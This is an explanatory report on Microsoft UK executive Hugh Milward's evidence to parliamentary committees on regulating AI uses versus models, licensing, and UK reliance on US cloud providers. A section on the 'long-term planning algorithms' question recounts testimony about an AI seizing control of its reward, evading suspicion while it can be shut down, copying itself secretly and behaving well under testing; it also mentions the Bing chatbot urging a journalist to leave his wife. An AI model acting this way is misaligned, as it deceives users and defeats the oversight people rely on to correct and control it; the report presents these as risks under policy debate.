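# Hugh Milward and Microsoft's evidence to Parliament on AI governance

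## Hugh Milward's job and the UK debate he joined

Hugh Milward is vice-president of corporate affairs at Microsoft UK. He has answered MPs' questions several times, and three of those appearances bear on how the UK should govern artificial intelligence (AI). They covered the governance of AI in February 2023, trade with the United States in February 2026, and AI and business in April 2026. The first came less than three months after OpenAI, in which Microsoft is a major investor, released ChatGPT, and five weeks before the government published its main policy paper on AI regulation. Because Milward speaks for Microsoft at these hearings, his answers are mainly of interest as a record of what a company with a large stake in the rules asked legislators to do.

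### Career and posts

Milward was Microsoft UK's Senior Director of Corporate, External and Legal Affairs by the spring of 2016. In *60 seconds with Hugh Milward*, an interview Microsoft dates to 4 May that year, he said his team negotiated contracts with major customers, helped firms with privacy and security questions, dealt with policymakers and ran the company's philanthropy. He was the first person without a legal background to hold the post, and had previously worked at McDonald's and Starbucks. He said he would focus on how government and society were responding to Microsoft, and use those views to adjust the business.

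His title has changed twice since then. He introduced himself as general manager for the same field at a Foreign Affairs Committee hearing on 29 June 2021 (transcript published by UK Parliament), and he still held that title in February 2023. By February 2026 he was vice-president of corporate affairs. The House of Commons Business and Trade Committee's notice for the April hearing, *Artificial Intelligence, business and the future of the workforce* (2026), gives the longer title "UK Vice President of Corporate Affairs".

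Aaron Bell, the MP who chaired the 2023 hearing, told colleagues that Milward's background was in "politics and reputation management". According to the House of Commons Science and Technology Committee's *Oral evidence* (2023), Bell added that Milward chaired the Tech Council of the Confederation of British Industry, which lobbies for employers, and sat on the advisory board of the Institute of Coding, which brings universities and employers together to teach digital skills. CogX's *Hugh Millward*, an undated conference biography that misspells his surname, gives much the same account of his background and lists him as a member of Microsoft's UK leadership team.

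He has also been a director of BritishAmerican Business, a transatlantic trade association. This is slightly relevant to the 2026 evidence because the association gave the committee its views on the US technology deal before the committee questioned Milward about it. The association's biography of him is undated, so it does not show whether he was still on the board then.

### The Digital Ethics Summit, December 2018

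Milward spoke publicly about AI ethics well before the first of the three hearings. On 4 December 2018 he spoke on ethical standards at a policy seminar, according to the contents list of Westminster eForum's *Next steps for UK artificial intelligence policy* (2018). Eight days later he addressed the annual Digital Ethics Summit run by techUK, the technology industry's trade association.

The record of that second speech is an article on Microsoft's own news site, *Companies should focus on AI ethics even if it hits profits*. The article is undated, but Margot James, then the digital minister, spoke before Milward, and the government published *Margot James' speech at techUK's Digital Ethics Summit* on 12 December 2018. Access Partnership's *Joining Forces for Digital Ethics* gives the same date for the event.

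Milward argued that companies must refuse to create AI that is unethical and could harm humanity, even if refusing affects their profits. The part about profits is Microsoft's paraphrase, but the article quotes him directly as saying that businesses need to "draw a line" and that "just because something can be done, doesn't mean it should be done". He also welcomed governments' attempts to regulate AI while it was still developing. He said the gap between a technology's adoption and its regulation had usually been wide and should be as narrow as possible.

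He gave no example of a product or a customer that Microsoft had turned away. Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, gave examples four months later. Claims Journal's *Microsoft Turned Down Facial-Recognition Sales on Human Rights Concerns* (2019) reports Smith's account of a law enforcement agency that wanted to run a face scan on everyone its officers pulled over. Microsoft concluded that the software would cause innocent women and members of minorities to be held for questioning more often than others, because developers had trained it mostly on pictures of white men. It told the agency that the technology was not the answer. Smith said the company had also declined to put facial recognition on cameras across a capital city. He did not name the agency, so outsiders have had little way to check the story. In 2023, Milward told the House of Commons Science and Technology Committee that Microsoft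 had made decisions about which customers could use its technology, again without naming one.

Five days after the summit, Microsoft (2018) published six principles for its work on facial recognition. The company promised that its terms of service would ban unlawful discrimination, and that it would keep the technology out of surveillance "that we believe will put" democratic freedoms "at risk". These commitments are more definite than Milward's speech, but Microsoft still judged its own conduct.

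People at the summit disagreed about whether that was enough. James told the audience that the best solutions "by far" would be voluntary ones. Elizabeth Denham, then the Information Commissioner, the UK's data protection regulator, wanted strong, enforceable laws alongside ethical standards, to leave less room for conduct that Access Partnership quotes her as calling "ethically questionable but legally acceptable". Milward's position had elements of both, since he asked companies to restrain themselves and also named regulating facial recognition as one of three priorities.

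### What a select committee can do, and what a company witness is worth

A select committee is a cross-party group of MPs that questions witnesses, publishes the transcripts and makes recommendations. It picks its own subjects within limits that the House of Commons sets. It cannot make law, and the government need not accept its recommendations. Ministers have committed only to answering each report within 60 days, and the Institute for Government, a think tank, notes that they often take longer.

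The House of Commons' *Guide for witnesses giving written or oral evidence* (2016) sets out committees' considerable formal powers over witnesses. Almost all committees can send for "persons, papers and records", and they can require a witness to answer a question. They can also put a witness on oath, so the law of perjury applies. They rarely use the first two powers and hardly ever the third. If someone defies a formal order to attend, the committee must ask the whole House to order attendance, according to Solicitors Journal's *Corporate witnesses and the risks of refusal*.

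Witnesses have absolute privilege, so nobody can sue or prosecute them over their evidence. In return they must answer carefully, fully and honestly, and anyone who deliberately misleads a committee commits a contempt of the House. A witness who discovers a mistake can send a note, which officials attach to the evidence. Microsoft has had to ask for such a correction. According to Briefly's *Microsoft asks UK Parliament to correct US sanction evidence*, a summary of a report in The Register, the company apologised for an inaccuracy in what Milward told MPs in February 2026 about its dealings with the International Criminal Court.

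These rules give a company witness good reason not to lie, but they do much less to prevent selective answers, and an organisation usually chooses its own witnesses. Microsoft sent Milward and Ashish Jaiman, who worked on disinformation and deepfakes, to the 2021 hearing, but Milward was its only witness at the three hearings on AI. He is well placed to say what Microsoft wants from the government and what it has promised its customers. It is less clear that a corporate affairs specialist can settle how a model behaves or what a proposed rule would do to the wider economy, so his answers on those points need support from other sources.

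At the 2021 hearing, Royston Smith, a Conservative MP, asked Milward about claims that LinkedIn, which Microsoft owns, had warned users that words such as "Tiananmen" in their profiles might get them blocked in China. According to the UK Parliament transcript, Milward replied that he did not know about the matter and could not speak for LinkedIn, and offered to write to the committee. The rules allow this, but it meant that MPs could not question him further about it at the hearing. Earlier that day, the committee had asked Harriet Moynihan of Chatham House, a foreign policy think tank, whether the UK should appoint an envoy to the larger technology companies. She supported the idea and called such partnerships important, mentioning Microsoft's office at the United Nations, but added that the private sector always has its own agenda and that its voice needs to be balanced with those of civil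 society and other actors.

### UK policy in February 2023

Milward gave evidence to the Science and Technology Committee on 22 February 2023. The government had created the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology earlier that month, and the committee later took the new department's name. The two hearings in 2026 were before the Business and Trade Committee, whose members approached AI through its effects on investment, trade and jobs.

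The UK had no general AI law in early 2023, and ministers did not plan one. Under what they called a pro-innovation approach, existing regulators would apply shared principles to AI in their own fields. For instance, the Information Commissioner's Office would cover personal data, and the Financial Conduct Authority would cover banks. *From Turing to Tomorrow*, a paper from the Centre for the Governance of AI, describes this as a light-touch policy of governing AI at the point of use without regulating the technology or its infrastructure.

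The government set out the full policy in a white paper, a formal statement of its plans, on 29 March 2023. It listed five principles: safety, transparency, fairness, accountability, and a way for people to contest decisions and obtain redress. At first the principles would have no legal force of their own. Regulators would take them into account when using their existing powers, and would gain no new ones.

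Under this arrangement, a financial regulator that already understands lending can act on a biased credit-scoring system without waiting for Parliament to define AI. Adrian Joseph of the telecoms company BT, who sat beside Milward in 2023 and was also a member of the government's advisory AI Council, praised the policy to the House of Commons Science and Technology Committee as "pro-innovation, sector specific and avoiding heavy regulatory infrastructure at the moment". The difficulty is with systems that don't belong to a single sector. The same large language model, a program that learns from vast amounts of text how to generate text, can draft a legal letter, advise a patient or write computer code, and in early 2023 no regulator had the job of examining the model itself. The release of ChatGPT made this gap much harder to ignore, and *From Turing to Tomorrow* dates wider doubts about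 the British approach from that point.

People usually contrasted the British plan with the European Union's AI Act, which was then a draft under negotiation. The EU wanted one law for all sectors, with duties that companies would have to meet before they put certain systems on the market. The two plans differed more clearly over whether to have a new law and duties before sale than over whether rules should depend on how AI is used. The European Commission's 2021 draft sorted AI systems largely by purpose, banning a few uses and setting strict requirements for others, such as recruitment. When Milward gave evidence, negotiators had not yet settled how far the law should also cover general-purpose models.

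### Regulating uses and regulating models

**Use-case regulation** sets rules on what people do with an AI system, whatever technology is behind it. For example, a rule might let hospitals rely on software to read cancer scans only if the software meets a standard of accuracy. **Model regulation** sets rules for an AI model and its developer that apply before the model is put to any particular use. For example, the developer of a large language model might have to test it for dangerous capabilities, such as helping people make weapons, and report the results before release.

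Milward drew the same distinction between regulating models and regulating uses when he spoke to the House of Commons Business and Trade Committee in February 2026. According to the committee's *Oral evidence* (2026), he said model regulation concerned whether customers understand a model's capabilities, its dependencies and what it is optimised for, in a consistent and usable form. This is a mild version of model regulation, based on disclosure to buyers, and his description left out the more demanding kinds, compulsory testing and licensing. His example for use-case regulation was facial recognition, which can log a person in to a computer or help a weapon find its target. He wanted heavy rules only for uses of the second sort.

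Use-case rules fall mainly on the organisation that uses a system, such as a hospital, bank or police force, whereas model rules fall on the developer. In practice the two are hard to separate. If a recruitment tool marks women down because of the data its developer trained it on, the employer may carry the legal duty but have no way to inspect the cause. Under model rules, the developer has to guess in advance what thousands of customers will do.

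Milward argued at length in 2023 for regulating uses of AI, but he had applied the same reasoning to other technologies before ChatGPT. Speaking to MPs about cyber-attacks and disinformation in 2021, he said the damage came from the way "bad actors are using technologies", not from the technologies themselves, according to the UK Parliament transcript.

### Microsoft's commercial position

Milward appeared before the House of Commons Science and Technology Committee in February 2023, just after Microsoft had made a new multibillion-dollar investment in OpenAI. Asked why Microsoft had invested, he said that the two companies shared values and that Microsoft could build OpenAI's kind of model into Word, Excel and Azure. Azure is Microsoft's cloud service, which rents customers computing power and software that run in the company's data centres. He compared Microsoft's products to Lego blocks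 that other firms assemble into services for their own users.

By April 2026 he was describing the company as "primarily an orchestration layer rather than a model developer". He meant that it mostly gives customers access to other firms' models, and he said it offered around 10,000 AI services, according to the House of Commons Business and Trade Committee's *Oral evidence* (2026). The description is fair but incomplete, because Microsoft also has an AI division that develops its own models.

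Microsoft has an evident interest in whether the law regulates AI models or their uses. If the law concentrates on uses, the first duty in many cases falls on Microsoft's customers, while OpenAI and Microsoft remain freer to develop and release models. But some rules on uses would bind Microsoft directly, because it puts AI into its own products, and strict limits on what hospitals or police forces may do would cost it sales. Microsoft's interest does not show that the argument for regulating uses is wrong, but it gave MPs reason to ask who would be responsible for a fault in the model itself.

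The government that writes the rules is also a Microsoft customer. Milward told MPs in 2023 that the Met Office, the national weather service, was building its latest supercomputer on Microsoft's cloud. The National Health Service also buys from the company. Digital Health's *MPs call for NHS to rely on UK tech firms instead of US giants* quotes the Labour MP Samantha Niblett as saying that Microsoft had "ripped off the NHS". A Microsoft spokesperson replied that the government had negotiated the national pricing framework itself.

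In June 2026 the business minister Kate Dearden confirmed that the Competition and Markets Authority was investigating Microsoft's business software, in an answer reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Microsoft* (2026). The regulator is looking at how the company bundles and licenses its products and how well they work with rivals' products, and it will decide whether to intervene.

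## The February 2023 hearing: regulate the uses of AI, not the AI itself

On 22 February 2023, Milward gave MPs on the House of Commons Science and Technology Committee his fullest account of why the law should regulate what people do with AI rather than the technology itself. He appeared with Jen Gennai, who led Google's responsible innovation team, and Adrian Joseph of BT. The panel answered the questions numbered Q97 to Q143 in the committee's transcript.

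Milward's view was already close to official policy, so he was asking ministers to keep to their existing approach. In July 2022, the Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport had proposed to regulate AI "based on its use and the impact it has" in a particular context.

### The argument

Milward first made this point at Q103, when Aaron Bell asked about political bias in ChatGPT's answers. He said the way to tackle bias was to regulate "the use case of AI" rather than the AI itself. He gave his reasons at Q119 and Q120, after Graham Stringer, a Labour MP, asked what would happen if China's government got hold of such products and used them against the Uyghurs, a mostly Muslim people in western China.

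Milward argued that the law should govern the uses of AI because one technology can do both good and harm. He said the same facial recognition technology could find a cancer in a scan, a missing child, a military target or a citizen whom a regime wanted to arrest. If Parliament restricted the technology, patients would lose the cancer scans. He also pointed out that Britain cannot control how Chinese developers build AI, but can control how anyone uses it in Britain. Rules on use would apply wherever a system came from, so people could "worry less about where it is developed". He added that Microsoft could do something similar through its licences, which let it refuse a customer one use of a product while allowing another.

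The example of the missing child and the wanted citizen supports regulating uses better than the cancer example does, because one facial recognition system could find both people. Software that finds tumours also analyses images, but developers train it on different data, and a system built to recognise faces cannot read a scan. Parliament could therefore put strict conditions on facial recognition without restricting tumour detection.

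Milward's point about China also doesn't fully support his argument. Britain cannot supervise a Chinese laboratory, but it could set conditions for selling AI models in Britain, as it does for imported medicines. British rules on the use of AI would not protect the Uyghurs either. In Milward's argument, their only protection is Microsoft's licences, which Microsoft itself writes and enforces.

### Releasing products gradually

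Microsoft had begun testing a chatbot in its search engine, Bing, two weeks before the hearing. When Bell asked at Q101 whether anything about the public's use of ChatGPT had worried him, Milward mentioned a journalist who had "spent a bit of time chatting to the service". He gave no details but was evidently referring to Kevin Roose of the New York Times, who had just published a long conversation in which the Bing chatbot told him it loved him and urged him to leave his wife.

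Milward accepted that such problems were "concerning", but defended the way Microsoft had released the product. He said the company could not develop it in secret and then launch it "because we will get it wrong". At Q131 he explained that Microsoft's engineers test a product first, then volunteers among the staff, and then small but growing numbers of people who have signed up, with the company correcting faults as they appear. He said Microsoft could not have learned what it did from the journalist's conversation without letting people use the chatbot.

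Gennai agreed that some harms are discovered only after the public has a product, though she said her team at Google also tries to break products before release. Gradual release makes sense for faults that are embarrassing and easy to reverse, but it is less reassuring where a fault could seriously harm the first few users, especially if the company alone decides when a product is ready. Michael Osborne, a professor of machine learning at Oxford, had told the House of Commons Science and Technology Committee four weeks earlier that competition was already affecting such decisions. He said Google had publicly said it was willing to "recalibrate" the risk it accepted in releasing AI tools, because of pressure from OpenAI.

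The Bing episode also poses a problem for the argument for regulating uses. Roose used the chatbot to chat, as Microsoft intended. The fault was in how the system responded, and Microsoft dealt with it by changing the product. It's hard to see how a rule on uses would have covered this, unless it was in effect a rule about how the system must behave.

At Q133 Dawn Butler, a Labour MP, asked Milward whether Microsoft made sure its testers were diverse. He said he did not know, and Bell suggested that he write to the committee. UK Parliament's *Governance of artificial intelligence (AI)*, a list of the inquiry's reports and letters, includes no letter from Microsoft. The inquiry's interim report, the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *The governance of artificial intelligence* (2023), lists one written submission from Microsoft, but the submission's reference number suggests that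 it predates the hearing. Microsoft may have replied privately.

Bell also asked whether Microsoft's staff could read what people typed into the chatbot. Milward first answered about business customers, saying that Lloyds could not see Vodafone's data. When Bell clarified that he meant ordinary users, Milward said "Search isn't encrypted" and did not dispute Bell's conclusion that employees could read an individual's search history.

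### The co-pilot principle and the EU

Stephen Metcalfe, a Conservative MP, asked at Q134 whether people should worry about where AI might lead. Milward said he was "pretty excited", largely because Microsoft worked on the principle that AI is "a co-pilot, not an autopilot" and helps people do things rather than replacing them.

This describes what Microsoft intends, but employers decide whether to use a product to help their staff or to employ fewer people. In January Osborne had agreed that AI was, for now, better thought of as an aid to workers. But he saw no reason why it should stay that way, and he expected it to take over routine tasks quickly. He also warned against letting organisations escape AI rules by having "a human dummy" approve whatever the system decides.

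In the same answer Milward said that the rules under discussion in Brussels would stifle innovation without solving the problems they targeted. At Q143 he called the EU "a model of how not to do it". His one request to ministers was to keep the UK's existing approach and avoid making the country unfriendly to business. He said international investors increasingly saw Britain as a tough place for regulation.

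Milward did not name a provision of the EU's draft that he objected to. The omission matters because the European Commission's draft already sorted AI systems largely by use, as he wanted British law to do. Katherine Holden of techUK had been more specific in January when, according to the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, she criticised the draft for its "static list of high-risk applications", which she thought would go out of date. But her objection was to how the law would list uses, which is not a reason to leave models unregulated.

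In June 2023, executives from 150 businesses raised an objection closer to Milward's. The European Parliament had added rules for foundation models, large models that developers can adapt to many tasks. The executives complained in an open letter that the new text would regulate these models heavily "regardless of their use cases".

Joseph was less dismissive of the EU than Milward. He said that some elements of its approach were worth looking at, along with Singapore's.

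### One model, many uses

Milward had compared Microsoft's products to Lego blocks, and the comparison illustrates the main difficulty with regulating only uses. Thousands of firms may build the same general-purpose model into their products. If its training introduced a fault, the fault may appear in all of them, and regulators for health, finance and employment would each have to discover it separately, which would be slow.

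Milward came close to accepting this at Q128, when he said that however many moderators a social media company hired, it would never solve the harms "unless we solve the problem at the algorithmic level". At Q141 he repeated that an algorithm's design matters as well as its use. When Butler asked at Q129 why AI companies should be trusted to regulate themselves, given that social media companies had promised to do so and it had not worked, Milward replied only that with AI "the need is to regulate the use rather than the AI itself".

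His statements are consistent if he meant that companies should govern design by their own principles while the law governs use. But the experience of social media counts against that division, because it had persuaded ministers that the law should cover the design of a service as well. When he spoke, Parliament was considering the Online Safety Bill, which rested on an approach that Carnegie UK (2022), a charitable foundation, said it had created, a legal duty of care, enforced by a regulator, which "focuses on systems and processes".

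The comparison with cars has a similar problem. Katherine Fletcher, a Conservative MP, asked at Q138 whether the same rules should cover a Model T Ford and a Bugatti Veyron. Milward said that if Britain regulated use, there would be no difference between them and any car invented later. But British law regulates both the car and the driving. Manufacturers must get approval for a new model before they sell it, and drivers need a licence and must obey the speed limit.

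Other companies were more willing to accept duties on developers. DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, told the same inquiry that responsibility should depend on which part of the supply chain was most likely to lead to harm and who could practically comply.

The best reply on Milward's side is that rules on use can be strict and can apply before anyone is harmed. Manish Patel, who runs the medical AI firm Jiva.ai, explained in January that to get an AI diagnostic tool into the NHS, its maker must run clinical trials and satisfy the medicines and devices regulator. Doctors will then want to know what data went into the tool. The regulator also knows how much error is tolerable in a cancer test, whereas the developer of a general-purpose model cannot know this for every use. Osborne also wanted regulators to judge each application on its merits. He doubted that anyone would find a single definition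 of AI, and thought the government should consider banning some uses, such as facial recognition by the police.

This is a good argument for rules on how AI is used, but a much weaker one that Britain needs no other rules. The argument works best where one regulator is clearly responsible and the harm arises in a setting that regulator knows.

### Systems that plan over long periods

At Q141 Fletcher asked about "long-term planning algorithms" that might one day be smarter than people. Given a mission, such a system might decide that the best way to achieve it was to remove all the cows, or all the humans, from the planet. She asked whether anyone could turn it off.

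Milward answered that he might not be the best person to ask. "I do not know what a long-term planning algorithm is," he said, adding that Microsoft was certainly not developing one. He suggested that Parliament should deal mainly with common problems but have principles ready for extreme ones. He called switching a system off the "option of last resort".

Fletcher was referring to evidence that Osborne and Michael Cohen, a doctoral student in engineering science at Oxford, had given the House of Commons Science and Technology Committee on 25 January. Cohen was worried about one class of system, which learns how the world works and uses that knowledge to choose actions that will earn it the most reward over a long period. The reward is a signal the developer uses to mark success, like the treat a trainer gives a dog.

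A dog trained in this way obeys its owner because that is the only way to get treats. If it finds the treat cupboard, it no longer needs to obey. Cohen said that a bear would probably take the treats by force. He feared that an AI system much more capable than people would be in the bear's position. Its surest way of getting reward would be to seize control of whatever delivers the reward, and then stop people from taking it back.

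Metcalfe suggested that people could simply pull the plug. Cohen agreed that they could with the systems of the day, but said that a system much smarter than people would avoid arousing suspicion while they could still turn it off, and might copy itself to a machine that nobody knew about. He also doubted that tests would help much, since a system might behave well until it had the means to do otherwise.

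This was a forecast about systems that did not yet exist, and Metcalfe called it unrealistic. Cohen saw only a small chance of such a system within five years, and said it might not come for another 60. He also thought many useful kinds of AI, such as systems that only make predictions, did not carry this risk. Osborne endorsed Cohen's evidence and thought the bleak scenario realistic.

Cohen's concern matters for Milward's argument because limits on use would not address it. The danger would come from how developers design and train the system, whatever the customer wants it for. Cohen proposed a form of model regulation that would cover only the design of this narrow class of algorithms.

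Gennai doubted that an AI system would get out of control, because humans set its objective and monitor it. Osborne had already told MPs that an objective set by humans might still lead to behaviour they did not want. His example was a dog in Paris in 1908. People gave it a steak for rescuing a child from the Seine, and it then began pushing children into the river so that it could rescue them.

Milward understandably did not recognise a phrase that is not standard in the industry. But his answer also went beyond his own proposal to regulate the uses of AI, since he said that principles should cover "not just the use but also the way in which the algorithm operates".

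### The Warnock comparison

At Q135, Metcalfe asked what legislators should do now to avoid regrets in 50 years' time. Milward recommended the example of Mary Warnock, the philosopher who led an inquiry into human fertilisation and embryology. He said the principles she produced "in '89 or thereabouts" were still relevant because they did not try to solve very specific technological problems.

The date is wrong. The government set up Warnock's committee in 1982, and it reported in 1984. Milward may have been thinking of the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Act, which Parliament passed in 1990.

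A more important problem is that Warnock's committee went beyond principles. It proposed banning experiments on human embryos more than 14 days after fertilisation, and it recommended a statutory body to license research and treatment. The 1990 Act put the 14-day limit into law, made it a crime to work on embryos without a licence, and created the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority, which licenses and inspects fertility clinics and embryo research.

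The comparison supports Milward's claim that well-chosen rules can outlast the technology of their day, since the 14-day limit was still in force when he spoke. The authority also licenses particular activities rather than embryology as a whole, which is in his favour. But one of those activities is research, which happens long before any patient is involved. Applied to AI, the precedent suggests a specialist regulator with power over development. The government was not planning one and Milward did not ask for one, although within months Microsoft supported licensing powerful models.

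### How the other witnesses compared

None of the other witnesses that day rejected the British approach, but most wanted to add to it. Gennai supported limits on use and a principles-based system. She added that Google also applied its principles while developing technology, and would not build AI for weapons or surveillance. Joseph thought the government's plans were right "for now". He wanted a clear definition of unacceptable risk and more technical skill among regulators. He worried most that Britain would come to depend on a few large technology companies, and he urged the government to back British language models. BT might well benefit from such a policy, but two academics on the next panel also argued for it.

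Milward's general position was supported by two computer scientists who did not work for a technology company, Wendy Hall of the University of Southampton and Nigel Shadbolt of Oxford. Hall, who sat on the government's AI Council with Joseph, said that Britain's focus on context could make it a world leader in regulation. Shadbolt preferred to look for harms rather than write "omnibus kind of regulations" for a technology whose effects nobody could foresee.

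But both wanted outsiders to be able to examine the systems themselves. Hall suggested audits to test systems whose workings nobody can explain. Shadbolt pointed to aviation software, which goes through exceptionally demanding tests, and said university researchers should be able to "kick the tyres" of AI models as hard as the companies do.

### What the committee concluded

The Science, Innovation and Technology Committee published its interim report on 31 August 2023. By then the government had confirmed in its white paper that it would focus on "the use of AI rather than the technology itself". The committee agreed that working through existing regulators was "a sensible starting point", but warned that the approach was already at risk of falling behind the technology.

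It called for a "tightly-focussed AI Bill" in the next session of Parliament that would at least require regulators to have due regard to the white paper's principles. It also recommended that the government check whether regulators needed new powers. Milward had asked ministers not to break what was working, and the MPs kept the structure he liked but concluded that it needed some legal force. They also observed that companies calling for regulation may be trying to protect a position they have already won.

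The Science, Innovation and Technology Committee published its final report, *Governance of artificial intelligence (AI)*, on 28 May 2024, shortly before a general election. The committee still thought the sector-by-sector approach was right, according to a press release on Wired-Gov, *We must fundamentally change the way we think about Artificial Intelligence*. It no longer asked for a bill straight away, but said the next government should be ready to legislate if regulators' existing powers and developers' voluntary commitments proved insufficient. It also said the £10 million the government had announced to help regulators respond to AI was clearly not enough.

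By this time British policy covered AI models as well as their uses. The government had founded the AI Safety Institute in 2023 to test advanced models, and the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee described it as a key element of the UK's system. The committee's MPs were concerned by reports that the institute was struggling to get access to developers' models before release. They recommended testing a model's outputs where nobody could explain how it worked. They concluded that existential risk, the danger Cohen had described, "may not be an immediate concern" but that policymakers should not ignore it.

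## The February 2026 hearing: support for an AI law, and reliance on American suppliers

Three months after Milward asked ministers to keep Britain's approach to AI as it was, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, called for a new regulator with the power to license the most advanced AI. CNN (2023) reported on 25 May that Smith also wanted safety tests and compulsory disclosure. He thought the rules should cover everything from the data centres that train models to the banks and hospitals that use them. OpenAI had asked for much the same a week earlier. In February 2026 Milward told MPs that Microsoft had drafted its own AI Bill.

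### Microsoft's case for licences

Smith made the argument at a techUK conference in London, comparing powerful models to aeroplanes and cars, which must pass a safety review. Accounts differ slightly on how firm he was. City AM's *Microsoft rallies behind licensing regime for AI firms to ensure safety* quotes him as saying that a powerful model "probably should get a licence". Microsoft's own account, *‘Eyes wide open’*, says "in Microsoft's view, there should be a licence".

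Microsoft gave the details for Britain in *Governing AI*, a "blueprint for the UK" written after the government's AI safety summit in November 2023. The company wanted governments to build on existing safety frameworks, require "safety brakes" on AI that controls critical infrastructure such as the electricity grid, and write a legal framework that follows the way companies build AI. It also asked them to promote transparency and academic access to AI, and to work with companies on AI's effects on society.

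The licences are part of the proposed legal framework, which treats AI as a stack of layers. The top layer is applications, such as a hospital's diagnostic tool, which existing regulators would supervise under existing laws. The next layer is models. Developers of the most capable models would have to meet safety and security requirements before release, and would then need a licence to deploy them for permitted uses. The bottom layer is data centres. Their operators would also need a licence, and to get one they would have to show that they had adequate security, complied with export controls and could keep people in control of systems that run critical infrastructure. A licensed model could run only in a licensed data centre.

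This goes well beyond what Milward asked for in 2023. Microsoft still welcomed the government's plan to rely on existing regulators, but said the most capable models and the data centres behind them also needed attention.

Licences would also bind Microsoft and its partner OpenAI, so the proposal was not simply a way to burden rivals. But large companies can bear the cost of compliance more easily than small ones, and Microsoft owns the kind of data centres that would qualify. A developer that wanted to let anyone download a powerful model could hardly meet the condition, since it could not control where people ran the model.

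The government moved partly in this direction on 6 February 2024, when it responded to the consultation on its white paper. It said it would not "rush to legislate", but for the first time it made a case for binding requirements on the few developers of highly capable general-purpose systems. The UK government's *UK signals step change for regulators to strengthen AI leadership* quotes Milward as welcoming the response and asking for "responsible and flexible regulation". He did not mention the binding requirements, and neither did Google DeepMind, Amazon or Cohere in the same press release. Tommy Shaffer Shane of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a think tank, did mention them, and was especially pleased that the government had recognised the need for new legislation. Milward's quotation is only two sentences long, so it is weak evidence of what he thought, but the requirements he left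 out were milder than the licences Microsoft had proposed.

### The draft AI Bill

On 10 February 2026 Milward appeared before the Business and Trade Committee, which was looking at trade and investment between Britain and the United States. He appeared alongside Ben Richardson of CoreWeave, an American company that rents out computing power for AI, and Jonathan Legh-Smith of UKQuantum, the quantum industry's association.

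Antonia Bance, a Labour MP, asked whether Milward would support changes that Washington might seek to Britain's digital services tax or the Online Safety Act. He said he was not aware of those conversations "when it comes to Microsoft". He added that the company had long advocated stronger regulation and had "gone as far as to write a draft AI Bill" (Business and Trade Committee transcript, *UK trade deal with the US, India and EU*, 2026).

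He described the Bill only as having "a series of sections that we think are sensible approaches". Nobody asked what the sections covered, whether they included licences or whether ministers had seen them. His answer therefore shows that Microsoft would accept some legislation, but not how much. When Bance asked whether Microsoft shared the American administration's tendency to see British online rules as an attack on US exporters, he said no.

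Later Sarah Edwards, another Labour MP, asked what changes to regulation would suit him, and he seemed content with things as they were. He said that "pausing a little rather than running headlong into AI regulation" had served Britain extremely well. He understood that ministers preferred to work across several sectors rather than through a single Bill, and he thought this was the right direction.

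Microsoft praised the government for waiting, so it was probably not eager to see its draft Bill become law. It may have wanted a text ready in case ministers changed their minds, which would be a reasonable precaution.

### Information for customers, or a licence

In 2023 Milward had argued almost entirely for rules on how AI is used. At the 2026 hearing he praised Britain's "balance between model and use case regulation" and called some rules on models "very sensible". He meant only mild rules that give customers consistent information about a model.

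An information rule is very different from licensing. If a bank wanted to build a loan advice service on an AI model, an information rule would require the model's developer to tell the bank, in a standard form, what the model is good at and where it is weak. The bank would then decide whether to use it. Under a licensing system, a public body would decide before release whether anyone could use the model.

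Information about a model helps when a fault would harm the customer or the customer would be held responsible for it, but it is much less useful when the danger is to other people. For example, a document describing a model's skill in chemistry will not deter someone who wants its help making a weapon.

Microsoft would also gain from an information rule as a buyer, because it sells access to many other companies' models. Two weeks later, Ginny Badanes, who runs Microsoft's Tech for Society programme, gave evidence to the Joint Committee on Human Rights, a committee of MPs and peers (*Human Rights and the regulation of artificial intelligence*, 2026). Peter Swallow, a Labour MP, asked her how Microsoft could control bias in its Copilot assistant when other companies' models powered it. She said Microsoft had more control over its own, smaller models, and checked other companies' models when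 it deployed them. Better information from developers would presumably make those checks easier.

Byrne, the Labour MP who chaired the trade hearing, suggested to Milward that the British approach was about as compatible as possible with the American one. Milward disagreed and said it sat between the American and EU approaches. He thought the American approach was "perhaps a little lighter touch" and said some regulation was necessary for people to trust AI. He thought the EU's was too bureaucratic and focused on "the wrong kinds of transparency", but did not say which kinds those were. Since August 2025 the EU's AI Act has required developers of general-purpose models to tell firms that build on them about the models' capabilities and limits, which is close to what he had just called sensible.

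He also said jurisdictions "not far away from here" regretted regulating so fast. He had some grounds for this, as the European Commission had proposed in November 2025 to delay part of the Act. But it mainly wanted to delay the rules for high-risk uses of AI, the type of regulation Milward prefers.

### Could Washington cut Britain off?

The sharpest exchanges were about Britain's dependence on American technology. In January, President Trump had threatened eight NATO allies with tariffs over Greenland, then backed down. Charlie Maynard, a Liberal Democrat MP, said that Microsoft was "completely embedded" in the British government's systems and asked whether the country should worry. Milward replied that Microsoft's data centres were "not on wheels" and that its investment would continue. Maynard welcomed the investment but said he was asking how safe Britain was.

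Byrne asked about data centres in Virginia, which run cloud services that parts of the British state and economy cannot do without. He called them choke points that Washington could use against Britain. Milward answered that technology was one of America's greatest exports and Britain was a long-standing ally, so there was "very little argument" for cutting it off. Byrne replied that the Americans had been threatening to invade Greenland.

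Milward's economic argument is a good reason to doubt that the US would shut down British cloud services altogether. Customers everywhere would start looking for other suppliers, and American companies would lose a lot of money. It is a weaker reason to doubt that the US would act against one person or organisation, because that would cost the US very little.

In an earlier answer about why Microsoft needs data to move freely between countries, Milward said that customers could get 1,800 of Azure's 10,000 or so AI services from within the UK. On these figures, British customers have to get more than four-fifths of the range from abroad.

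Milward thought Britain should respond by concentrating on adopting AI, rather than building everything itself or copying expensive infrastructure and models. He told the Labour MP Dan Aldridge that in past industrial revolutions the benefits had often gone to the countries that put a technology to work fastest, rather than to its inventors. His advice may well make economic sense, but it doesn't answer the MPs' question about security. Adopting American services faster would leave Britain with more to lose if those services stopped, and Microsoft is among the companies that would sell them.

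### The prosecutor's email account

Maynard cited the case of Karim Khan, the chief prosecutor of the International Criminal Court, which had issued an arrest warrant for Israel's prime minister. The US government had sanctioned Khan in February 2025. Maynard told the committee that, according to an Associated Press report later that year, Microsoft had cancelled Khan's email address. He acknowledged that Microsoft disputed this, but doubted that the news agency would have said Khan's email had stopped working if it had not.

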